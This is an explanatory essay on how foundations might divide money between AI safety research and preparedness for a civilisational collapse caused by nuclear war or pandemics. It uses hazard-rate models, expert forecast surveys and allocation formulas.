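# Dividing resources between research and preparedness when civilisation might collapse first

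## What is the choice between research and preparing for collapse?

Some foundations and researchers focus on problems that will matter most when a particular technology arrives. The standard example is AI safety research, which aims to make advanced artificial intelligence do what its developers and users intend. Most of the benefit of this work depends on an industrial civilisation surviving long enough to build the technology. A large enough nuclear war or pandemic could end that civilisation first. People who take this possibility seriously have asked whether some of the money and labour now going to research should go instead to helping survivors feed themselves, preserve their knowledge and rebuild.

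A hypothetical foundation has $10 million to give away this year. It funds AI safety research because its staff expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, within about ten years. They also think there is a one in twenty chance that a war or an engineered disease will bring down industrial civilisation before then. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real, because money spent on emergency food supplies can't also go to a safety laboratory. The foundation has to decide whether the risk of collapse should change its grants, and if so by how much.

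The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, allocated about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post, sorted the 89 recipients by cause from their websites and estimated that roughly $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and $161,000 to all other global catastrophic risks. The last figure is uncertain, with low and high estimates of $30,000 and $292,000, and some of the biosecurity money may well also help people survive a collapse. Moving one per cent of the total from AI to the "other" category would roughly triple that category's funding, though its small size doesn't show that it is underfunded. The fund's money is also limited, and its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round application announcement* put the main track for 2026 at $10 million to $20 million.

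### What counts as a collapse

Civilisational collapse here means a worldwide loss of industry, large-scale government and long-distance trade that leaves survivors. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied for the Forethought Foundation whether such a collapse would lead to human extinction, uses a definition that is easier to measure. She counts civilisation as collapsed when approximately all of the world's critical systems have produced little or none of their usual output at the same time for more than six months. These systems are industrial farming, water supply, electricity, transport, telecommunications and effective government. Traditional farming is not on her list, so a world of subsistence farmers with no power grid would count as collapsed even if most of them had enough to eat.

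Scholars of ancient societies often define collapse differently. According to University College Cork's *What is societal collapse*, researchers commonly define it as a simplification of society, in which hierarchies flatten or systems of government break up. The end of the colonial empires in the mid-20th century was a collapse by that definition, though most people would celebrate it. The paper instead favours defining collapse as a loss of collective capacity. This is closer to what a funder needs, because a funder worries about whether anyone can still run a hospital or a chip factory, and much less about the number of layers of officials.

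An ordinary disaster, even a terrible one, leaves working economies elsewhere that can send help. The death toll does not determine whether an event counts as a collapse. Rodriguez considers a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but leaves roads, power lines and the climate intact. Most of the experts she interviewed thought it exceedingly unlikely that all critical systems would then fail worldwide. Some, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a handbook on rebuilding civilisation, disagreed, pointing to how tightly interconnected the modern economy is. If the majority is right, four billion people could die without a collapse in the sense used here.

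Civilisation could collapse without humanity coming close to extinction. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Rodriguez estimates that the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth is between 100 and 1,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers as one of three forms of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a permanent dystopia. In all three, humanity permanently loses its long-term potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment, so that people live as foragers permanently. The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* states that a regional collapse does not qualify. A collapse from which people rebuild does not qualify either.

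"Rebuild" is a vague word. According to *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on what follows catastrophes short of extinction, writers rarely define recovery and have no standard definition. The essay proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. Although it seems odd at first to stop at the point where things become dangerous again, this definition separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether survivors can get back to an industrial society, and whether that society then gets through the danger safely.

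### Four uses for the same money

The foundation with $10 million could spend it on research, on prevention, on preparedness or on knowledge preservation.

Research here means work that is useful mainly if civilisation lasts until a transformative technology arrives. A transformative technology is one that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and in this literature it is nearly always AGI. A typical example of such research is a grant to a laboratory that tests whether AI systems follow their developers' intentions.

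Prevention lowers the probability of a collapse. For example, work on nuclear early-warning systems can make a false alarm less likely to start a war. The word can mislead, because AI safety research also tries to prevent a catastrophe, but one caused by AI. Most of that research does nothing about the war or pandemic that might come earlier.

Preparedness is work done before a collapse that helps people survive it and recover. The most common example is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

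Knowledge preservation is a form of preparedness with its own methods and sceptics. It keeps information and skills usable after a collapse, for instance by printing technical manuals on durable paper and storing copies in several countries.

In practice, a project can fit more than one category. A factory that can produce a new vaccine quickly counts as prevention because it may stop an outbreak from causing a collapse, but it could also be very useful to survivors if the outbreak wasn't contained. A self-sufficient settlement that shelters people could also house an archive. For a funder, the category matters less than which probability the grant changes.

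### Who is choosing

An individual researcher, a funder and a whole field can agree on every fact about collapse and still have good reasons to act differently.

The researcher is choosing a career, which is hard to divide. Someone with ten years of training in machine learning cannot turn five per cent of it into expertise on crop storage. The choice also depends on who else is available. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example with two people. Carlie would do 7 units of good in outreach or 2 in research, and Dave would do 4 in outreach or 1 in research. Dave is better at outreach than at research, and he is a worse researcher than Carlie. Yet the pair does the most good when Dave does the research and Carlie does the outreach, for a total of 8 units against 6 the other way round. By the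 same logic, a safety researcher who would make a decent organiser of food reserves has to ask whether someone else could organise them with less loss to research.

The researcher also makes decisions for a household, such as whether to store a few weeks of food or live outside a likely target city. A family can have good reasons to take these steps without holding any view about the long-term future.

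The main difficulty for a funder dividing money between research and preparedness is that other funders react to its choices. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* warns against "single-player thinking", in which a donor works out the best action by assuming that everybody else's actions stay fixed. Suppose a research institute is short of $100,000. A donor who fills the gap may credit the gift with all of the institute's extra work, but other donors would probably have filled it in time. The gift still achieved something, since those donors can now spend their money elsewhere. Similarly, if no one else would have paid for a preparedness project, a grant for it increases the total amount of preparedness work. If another foundation was about to pay, the grant frees money for whatever that foundation likes next best, which could be AI safety research.

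A field, meaning all the people and institutions that share roughly these aims, decides how to divide resources across a portfolio. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the best general argument for spreading them. It describes three barriers between a threat and human extinction. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or permanently blocking recovery. The chance that the threat causes extinction is the product of the chances that it gets through each barrier. If these are 20%, 50% and 10%, the risk of extinction is 1%, and halving any one of them reduces it to 0.5%. But a cut of the same number of percentage points reduces the risk more at a barrier the threat is less likely to get through. Taking ten points off the 20%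 halves the total risk, while taking ten points off the 50% reduces it by only a fifth.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore compare barriers by how much it costs to halve the chance of a breach at each one. The first halvings are usually the cheapest, so once a field has paid for the easy improvements at one barrier, the next million does more at another, and a large budget ends up spread over all three. They say this holds only when the total is large, because a small budget may run out before the cheap improvements at the best barrier do. They also allow for barriers that are nearly useless against a given threat. Once a large asteroid has struck, for example, hardly any response can keep the damage local, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

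The model has two limits here. It concerns extinction, so it includes a collapse from which people recover only as a stage on the way to something worse. It also divides money among defences against a given risk or set of risks without determining how much each risk deserves, so it cannot be used to set the share for AI safety research. The point about diminishing returns still applies, and it explains why a rule for the whole field is a poor rule for its individual members.

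Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, and its members agree that $5 million of it should go to preparedness, but only $1 million does. A funder who controls $2 million of the total and now spends it on research should move all of it to preparedness, rather than copy the field's target ratio and move $100,000, because the full $2 million would still bring preparedness to only $3 million. But if three funders of that size each do this without coordinating, preparedness gets $7 million, which is $2 million over the target. If preparedness already received $10 million, none of them should add anything.

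Ord told Fitch that people should ask "What should humanity do?" alongside "What should I do?" The distinction matters here because, even if humanity neglects preparedness, a particular researcher may still be right to stay in the laboratory.

### From Vinge's talk to the present debate

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist, gave an early public talk on the question in February 2007 at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology produces creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way, making prediction hopeless from then on. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe, but asked what people should plan for if it didn't happen.

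Vinge imagined that strong AI never appears because programmers never learn to write the software. Huge projects fail, demand for better hardware dries up, and progress in chips stalls. He described three futures that could follow. In "A Return to MADness" (a pun on mutually assured destruction), environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and a brief nuclear war sends humanity into a decline that ends in extinction. In "The Golden Age", the population settles peacefully at around three billion. In "The Wheel of Time", a long series of disasters weakens or destroys civilisation, which recovers each time. Vinge thought this last future the most probable. Its lasting heroes would be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost tools.

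Vinge acknowledged that people knew little about how far population and technology would fall in each cycle, how long a cycle would last, whether full recovery is possible, and which disasters are the hardest to recover from. He could suggest only a few books, including his own novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, and said he would like to see better references. He thought part of the problem was that humanity has only one history to learn from. Medical researchers learned about diet and exercise from the Framingham study, which followed the residents of a Massachusetts town for decades, but nobody can run a similar study on a few hundred civilisations.

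He therefore proposed self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. They would survive a disaster here, and over many centuries they would also provide the separate histories that people could compare. The obstacle was the price of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, and he urged people to reject any grand programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut that price at least tenfold. He saw some force in the objection that cheap access to space comes close to being a weapon of mass destruction. His settlements are preparedness, as the term is used above, on the largest scale, and are far beyond the means of a foundation with $10 million.

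In Vinge's story, the technology fails to arrive for reasons unrelated to any collapse, and the collapses come afterwards. Funders now worry that a collapse may come before the technology, which they assume is on its way. Vinge's questions about recovery apply in either case and still need answers.

*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a 2022 forum post, proposed archives of AI safety research and havens where researchers could carry on after a collapse. It suggested that people not already on a research career should set these up. The philosopher William MacAskill later argued in "Rerunning the Time of Perils" that even a collapse followed by recovery could endanger the long-term future, because the rebuilt civilisation might have to go through the invention of advanced AI again.

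### What the decision depends on

The foundation needs to estimate the probability *c* that a collapse comes before the transformative technology, and the probability *u* that humanity never recovers from such a collapse. Their product is the chance of a collapse that is also an existential catastrophe. If *c* is 5% and *u* is 10%, that chance is one in 200. Two people who agree about the danger of nuclear war can still disagree widely about this product if only one of them expects survivors to rebuild.

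It must then judge how much harm a collapse does even when people recover. Billions may have died, which is reason enough for many funders to act. The losses to the long-term future are harder to estimate. They include the delay, the safety research that nobody can read any more, and the risks of facing the same dangers again.

Finally, the choice depends on the marginal value of each use, meaning the good that the next unit of money or labour would do. A high *c* does not justify a preparedness project that would make no difference to survivors. Research that is useful only if civilisation continues loses value as *c* rises, though it may still be the better use of resources if it reduces the risk from AI enough. Prevention has the added advantage that lowering *c* makes research already funded more likely to be used.

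## How likely is a collapse before transformative technology arrives?

The probability *c* is the chance of a collapse before transformative technology arrives, which is easy to confuse with the chance of a collapse this century. A collapse in 2080 would not waste research that had helped make AGI safe in 2040. Suppose someone puts the chance of collapse by 2100 at 20% and thinks every year is equally risky. Her *c* is about 2% if she expects AGI in about seven years, and close to 20% if she expects it at the very end of the century.

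### Which event comes first

The simplest model gives each event a constant hazard rate, meaning the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let *h* be the hazard rate of collapse and *a* the hazard rate of the technology's arrival, and assume that neither event affects the other. The probability that neither has happened after *t* years is exp(−(*h* + *a*)*t*). For a collapse to come first in the short interval *dt* after that, the world must go *t* years without either event and then collapse, which has probability *h* · exp(−(*h* + *a*)*t*) · *dt*. Summing over all future times gives

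*c* = *h* / (*h* + *a*).

If the annual chance of collapse (*h*) is 1% and the annual chance that transformative technology arrives (*a*) is 4%, collapse makes up one-fifth of the combined chance, so the probability that it comes first (*c*) is 20%. The odds of collapse coming first are *h* to *a*, or 1 to 4.

Forecasters usually give a median date instead of a rate. With a constant rate, a median *m* years away corresponds to *a* = ln 2 / *m*, or about 0.69 divided by *m*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI from a survey in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an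 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. That is 24 years away, so *a* is about 2.9% a year. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from anyone who signs up, had a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. That is about six years away, so *a* is about 11.6% a year.

The table combines these two dates with two values of *h* chosen purely for illustration.

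| Hazard rate of collapse | *c* if the median arrival is 24 years away | *c* if it is 6 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| 1% a year | 26% | 8% |

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI before 2100. In that case, civilisation stays exposed for at least 74 years, and at 1% a year the chance of a collapse in that time is about 52%. Including this possibility raises the overall chance of a collapse from 26% to about 31%, counting only collapses before 2100.

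Two forecasters with the same median can also have different values of *c*, because late arrivals add many years of exposure. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly 24 years, *c* at a 1% hazard rate would be 21%. The constant-rate model gives 26% because it includes some much longer waits. The model fits the panel's answers fairly well. The median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming arrival before 2100, compared with 31% and 68% in the model.

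Newer forecasts give much earlier dates. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The midpoint, a 50% chance over about fourteen months, corresponds to a hazard rate of roughly 60% a year. *c* would then be about 0.3% with the lower hazard rate of collapse and 1.6% with the higher one. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, from which they inferred that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. Their forecast has moved so far in three months that it could easily move again, in either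 direction.

The Metaculus forecast has moved both earlier and later. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and 2033 a year later. 80,000 Hours also criticises the question's definition of general AI, which requires robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, so part of the gap between 2032 and 2050 may come from forecasters predicting different kinds of system.

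### From a death toll to a collapse

The main surveys of nuclear and pandemic risk cover the use of a weapon or a given number of deaths. To get *h* from them, a funder has to multiply the yearly rate of each disaster by the chance that it causes a worldwide collapse, then add up the results.

In the largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the project. Ten million people is about one in 800 of those alive, and a regional war could kill that many while leaving most of the world's factories and power stations standing.

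In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants forecast, among other questions, whether nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They argued about their forecasts in teams and revised them over several months. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley collected individual estimates of the probability of a full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine.

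| Event | Forecasters | Probability | Approximate yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% | Williams and colleagues |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.7% | Williams and colleagues |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million before 2045 | Experts; superforecasters | 5%; 1% | 0.26%; 0.05% | Williams and colleagues |
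| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Nuclear experts; superforecasters | 8%; 4% | 0.11%; 0.05% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Full-scale nuclear war within 100 years | Ord; Shulman and Thornley themselves | 5%; about 3% | 0.05%; 0.03% | Shulman and Thornley |

The yearly rates differ by a factor of about 70, and much of that is because the estimates are for different events. A 2% yearly chance of a nuclear attack is compatible with a 0.05% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. Estimates from a single group also vary with the severity of the event. In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median answers for nuclear war were 30% for more than a million deaths, 10% for more than a billion and 1% for extinction, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013).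 A worldwide collapse probably falls between a billion deaths and extinction in severity, so these answers would put the chance of one from nuclear war anywhere from 1% to 10%.

How likely a large nuclear war is to cause a collapse depends heavily on nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. Shulman and Thornley cite Rodriguez's estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would starve 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower risk of severe cooling and a better emergency response, but he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths. Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed even more. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

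Estimates for engineered pandemics are further apart. Shulman and Thornley multiplied two Metaculus forecasts, a 33% chance that the human population falls by at least a tenth within a five-year period before 2100 and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause. The product is 7.6%, or about 0.1% a year. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.8% for a similar event, roughly a tenth as much. The institute kept this question out of the team discussions because it worried that participants might write down dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and Williams and the institute warn that they don't represent the field, since the organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk.

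A pandemic would also have to be more severe to cause a collapse, because it leaves machines intact. Most of Rodriguez's interviewees thought civilisation could withstand losing even half its people if its machines survived. The disease would have to kill or frighten away the people who run critical systems almost everywhere at once.

A long worldwide blackout, by contrast, would kill few people on its first day but would directly stop most of Rodriguez's critical systems. A probability for "loss of the grid" means little unless the forecaster specifies how much of the world loses power and for how long. If a solar storm or cyberattack disabled one continent's grid for two months, other continents could still send equipment. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could also damage a grid, so a funder who adds a separate grid risk should leave out the part already counted under nuclear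 war. David Denkenberger and his co-authors estimate the risk of grid loss in their cost-effectiveness models of preparedness.

If every war or engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity also brought down civilisation, the superforecasters' figures would add up to about 0.06% a year, and the nuclear experts' figure plus the Metaculus figure would come to about 0.2%. The lower hazard rate in the first table is therefore near the top of these forecasts, and the 1% rate is about five times the larger total. Including natural pandemics, grid failures and unfamiliar hazards would raise the totals, while excluding disasters that civilisation survives would lower them.

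If the foundation with $10 million treats its ten years to AGI as a median, its *c* of 5% implies a hazard rate of about 0.36% a year. The range from 0.06% to 0.2% would give a *c* of roughly 1% to 3%. Its staff may still be right, but they would need a reason for the higher estimate, such as a particular worry about the grid.

Some totals also include AI. Shulman and Thornley, for example, combine Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% a decade. A disaster caused by AGI can't come before AGI, so a funder estimating *c* should exclude the AI risk. The remainder is about 8% a century, or 0.08% a year, which is probably too low because Ord's 3% covers only pandemics that cause an existential catastrophe.

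### Why the two rates are linked

Neither rate is constant. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a 25% chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If one person held both views, the overall 5% would be an average of 10% with an invasion and about 3.3% without one. The median expert also thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The yearly rate is therefore an average over many fairly safe years and a few very dangerous ones. The median expert thought governments could halve the risk by adopting six policies, including a secure crisis network between national leaders.

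The risk of collapse in the next ten years may also differ from the risk in later decades. Shulman and Thornley note that most nuclear risk may come from future technologies that threaten a country's ability to retaliate, since these would give its enemies a reason to strike first. The worst period for engineered pandemics may also be more than a decade away. Better preparation in later decades would offset some of this later risk. If most of the danger does come later, a century-long average overstates the risk before an early AGI.

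Faster AI progress shortens the time in which a collapse could come first, but it may also make each of those years more dangerous. Most teams in the 2022 tournament expected technology to make pathogens easier to synthesise or modify, and advanced AI could make this happen sooner. It might also help a country find its rival's hidden missiles. Because the odds of collapse coming first are *h* to *a*, faster AI lowers *c* only if *a* grows by a larger factor than *h*. In the case where *h* is 0.2% and *a* is 11.6%, *c* is 1.7%, but it would rise to 2.5% if AI progress doubled *a* and tripled *h*.

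War could also change when AGI arrives. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that it would tend to bring AGI forward, since wars lead governments to spend heavily on technology and take risks to get it first. Its main evidence is that countries developed nuclear weapons during or after conflicts, from the Manhattan Project to Pakistan's programme. But a war can also destroy what AI developers depend on. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so an invasion could raise *h* and lower *a*. If it doubled *h* and halved *a* in the same example, the odds would quadruple and *c* would go from 1.7% to about 6.5%. A rush of military spending on AI could undo part of that increase.

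A deliberate slowdown would also raise *c*. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to make the AI systems expected in 2027 safe. A five-year pause would add about one percentage point to *c* at a hazard rate of 0.2%, and four or five points at 1%. Supporters of a pause can accept this increase if they think the extra time would reduce the risk from AI by more.

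### How far to trust a perceived probability

A funder can't observe *h*, so it has to act on an estimate, and experience corrects estimates of rare events slowly. Suppose someone initially thinks that *h* is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1% a year. Civilisation has not collapsed in the 81 years since 1945. The chance of this is about 85% at the lower rate and 44% at the higher one, so the record should move her only to odds of about two to one in favour of the lower rate. Single forecasts are even harder to judge. In 2005, experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but that is weak evidence against their forecast, which gave an 80% chance of no attack.

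Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and recent ones have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that AI achieved a gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

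If the same people also expect AGI too late, *a* is higher than they think and *c* is lower. That is some reason to give the 2050 median less weight. The evidence is indirect, though, because the tests mostly cover mathematics, programming and revenue, while the institute's definition of AGI requires strong performance in every non-physical occupation. These misses are also little evidence of how well superforecasters forecast nuclear war.

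The gap between experts and superforecasters grows with the severity of the event. In the 2022 tournament, nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, but more than seven times theirs for extinction (0.55% against 0.074%). The institute suggests that the groups may disagree less about whether a war will happen than about nuclear winter. Participants also disagreed about the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe. Some took it as zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the organisers had hoped discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but it didn't. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve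 within a few years, so their record can't settle who is right about 2100.

Many people suspect that specialists overrate the dangers in their own field, since people who fear nuclear war, for example, are more likely to study it. The tournament only partly supports this. Nuclear experts and experts in other fields both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and the public put it at 10%. For extinction, nuclear experts gave 0.55%, nearly three times the 0.19% from experts in other fields, but general experts on existential risk gave 0.7%. With only 13 nuclear experts, small differences mean little. The comparison would also miss any bias that all the expert groups share, and the organisers had looked for some of the experts among people already worried about catastrophes.

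A careful person should therefore keep a range of estimates, and it should be wider than the spread of experts' median answers, which leaves out how unsure each expert is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other half (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

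She can then work out *c* for each plausible pair of rates and average the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks that pair is. Suppose she gives a hazard rate of 0.2% a weight of 80% and a rate of 1% a weight of 20%, and thinks the two arrival dates in the first table are equally likely. Her *c* is then about 6.6%, and half of it comes from the 1% rate, which she considers unlikely. She would learn more by investigating whether *h* could be as high as 1% than by refining her estimate of the lower rate.

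## How should the chance of collapse change the split of resources?

The right split of money between research and preparedness depends on the chance of collapse, how much good each use could do, and how quickly each runs out of worthwhile projects. If the chance of collapse is 5%, the right share for preparedness could be zero or well above 5%.

### An equation for the split

The usual economic rule for dividing a budget is to move money until the next dollar would do the same expected good in either use, since further moves would then gain nothing. As long as the next dollar would do more good in preparedness than in research, moving money there from research helps.

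Let *s* be the share of the budget that goes to preparedness, which leaves 1 − *s* for research. The function *f* describes how the results of research grow with its share, and *g* does the same for preparedness. *V_R* and *V_P* measure how much is at stake in each case and how far the work can change it. Research pays off only if civilisation lasts until the technology arrives, which has probability 1 − *c*. Preparedness pays off only if collapse comes first. The expected good from the whole budget is then

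(1 − *c*)·*V_R*·*f*(1 − *s*) + *c*·*V_P*·*g*(*s*).

Write *f*′ and *g*′ for the extra result from a little more spending. Moving a little money from research to preparedness loses (1 − *c*)·*V_R*·*f*′(1 − *s*) and gains *c*·*V_P*·*g*′(*s*), so the best split satisfies

(1 − *c*)·*V_R*·*f*′(1 − *s*) = *c*·*V_P*·*g*′(*s*).

Nobody has measured the two functions in this simple illustration, but it still separates disagreements about the probability of collapse from disagreements about what money can do.

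*V_P* can be small even if a collapse would put the entire long-term future at stake. This happens if no advance preparation would affect whether survivors rebuild, or if they are almost certain to rebuild anyway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the chance of permanent failure after a collapse as an open question. They consider strengthening resilience especially important if failure is likely, but if even great destruction hardly affects humanity's long-run survival, they think it matters more to work on the dangers that could overcome resilience anyway.

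To get an actual number for *s*, assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, and the value of the next dollar is proportional to one divided by the amount already spent. The equation becomes (1 − *c*)·*V_R* / (1 − *s*) = *c*·*V_P* / *s*, which gives

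*s* = *c*·*V_P* / (*c*·*V_P* + (1 − *c*)·*V_R*).

With *c* at 5%, preparedness gets 5% of the budget if *V_P* equals *V_R*, about 1% if *V_P* is a fifth of *V_R*, and about 9.5% if *V_P* is twice *V_R*. If the foundation with $10 million were the only funder, it would spend roughly $500,000, $100,000 or $950,000 on preparedness in these three cases.

A funder who doesn't know *V_P* should use its average, not its most likely value. If she thinks *V_P* is equally likely to be zero or twice *V_R*, its average equals *V_R* and the best share for preparedness is 5%. Strictly, she should average the product *c*·*V_P*, since the two may rise together. A severe nuclear winter would make a war more likely to bring down civilisation and might also make emergency food more valuable.

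### How fast the good projects run out

These answers depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption. The table keeps *c* at 5% and varies only how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as spending grows, using the same rate for both uses.

| Fall in the next dollar's value when spending doubles | Share if *V_P* is a fifth of *V_R* | Share if they are equal | Share if *V_P* is twice *V_R* |
|---|---|---|---|
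| 29% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% (logarithmic) | 1% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 75% | 9% | 19% | 24% |

Two funders could agree on *c*, *V_P* and *V_R* and still recommend shares of 0.3% and 19%, because they disagree about how much more research money would achieve. If research still has plenty of good projects to fund at the current level of spending, funders should move little money out of it. A larger share should go elsewhere, even when collapse is unlikely, if research is short of capable people and another grant would mostly raise salaries.

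With constant returns, the next dollar is worth the same however much anyone has already spent, so the whole budget should go to one use. At a *c* of 5%, it should all go to preparedness if *V_P* is more than 19 times *V_R*, and to research otherwise. Constant returns are unrealistic for a whole field but fairly accurate for a single donor whose gifts are too small to use up the good projects in either area.

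Logarithmic returns are also unrealistic when spending is close to zero. They make the first dollar enormously valuable, so the formula always allocates some money to preparedness. But half a refuge may shelter nobody, and an archive may be useless without a plan for maintaining and finding it. If a project needs $2 million before it achieves anything and the formula assigns it $500,000, the choice is between funding it fully and not funding it at all.

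### Why a donor shouldn't copy the ideal share

The share *s* describes everyone's spending combined, so it is a target for the field and not for each donor. A small donor does more good by giving to whichever use the world underfunds, and the formula shows how much more. With logarithmic returns, a *c* of 5% and equal *V_P* and *V_R*, if preparedness receives 1% of the total, the next dollar does about 5.2 times as much good in preparedness as in research. If preparedness receives 10%, the next dollar does less than half as much good there as in research.

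Finding out what the world spends is harder. *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, divides philanthropic grants on nuclear weapons between work that takes effect before the first nuclear strike and work that takes effect after it. It finds that the second kind gets at most one-thirtieth of the money. That share includes doubtful cases, and James Acton of the Carnegie Nuclear Policy Program said he would be surprised if the true share were that high.

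Preparedness as defined here gets even less, because the broader category also covers keeping a small nuclear war from growing, crisis hotlines and missile defence. Government spending could change this conclusion, since parts of the US military plan for what happens when deterrence fails, and Founders Pledge could not work out how much they spend. One reader of the forum version of *Philanthropy to the right of boom* suggested in a comment that response and resilience might each get a hundred times less than prevention, because people who study the effects of nuclear war mostly hope to prevent one.

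A low share is evidence of underfunding only if the work is promising. Founders Pledge makes this point and looks for reasons why donors stay away. Some of these reasons have nothing to do with how well the work would go. For instance, planning for the aftermath is associated with Cold War hawks, and Acton said people on the right avoid it because they would look like Dr. Strangelove. Other donors think a nuclear war would almost certainly become total, which would be a good reason to stay away if true. Founders Pledge replies that nobody knows, since no such war has happened.

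Elsewhere, Founders Pledge advises funders who are unsure what works to favour neglected strategies. Logarithmic returns give that advice some support. If returns are logarithmic and work on what to do after a first strike gets one-thirtieth of the money, the current division is right only if that work is about 29 times less promising than the rest. Someone might believe this, but it is a strong claim given how thin the evidence is. Prevention has neglected areas too. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy between the United States and rival powers.

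Founders Pledge also recommends "robust diversification", which includes combining strategies so that when one does badly, another is likely to do well. Research and preparedness fit this description because they are useful in opposite cases. However, a funder who wants to do the most expected good gains from spreading money only because returns diminish. Founders Pledge's concern about the worst wars, whose damage may grow faster than their size, is a better argument, but a careful estimate of *V_P* would already include that.

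### Research that pays off sooner

The risk of collapse also affects which research to fund. At a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that civilisation lasts another *T* years is exp(−*hT*), so research that pays off after *T* years keeps that fraction of its value.

| Hazard rate of collapse | Value lost by research that pays off in 5 years | Value lost by research that pays off in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
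| 0.2% a year | 1% | 6% |
| 1% a year | 5% | 26% |

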